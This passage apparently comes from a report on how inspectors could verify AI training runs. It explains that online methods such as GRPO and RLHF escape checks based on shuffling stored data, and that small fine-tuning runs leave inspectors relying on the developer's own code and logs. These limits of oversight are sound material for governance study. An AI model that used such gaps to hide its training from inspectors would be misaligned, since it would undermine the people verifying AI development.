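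The gap affects GRPO on school arithmetic and RLHF on polite replies as much as GRPO on repositories, so it also has little to do with agents. It doesn't affect DPO on stored booking attempts or supervised fine-tuning on stored bug repairs, because those files are complete before training starts and an inspector can have them shuffled.

Scale is another limit. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for workloads that occupy thousands of chips for months, but a single modern chip could do Yu's fine-tuning stage in minutes. For runs that small, an inspector would depend on the code, environment files and logs that the developer hands over. Baker and colleagues also expect their technical methods to need considerable research before states can rely on them.
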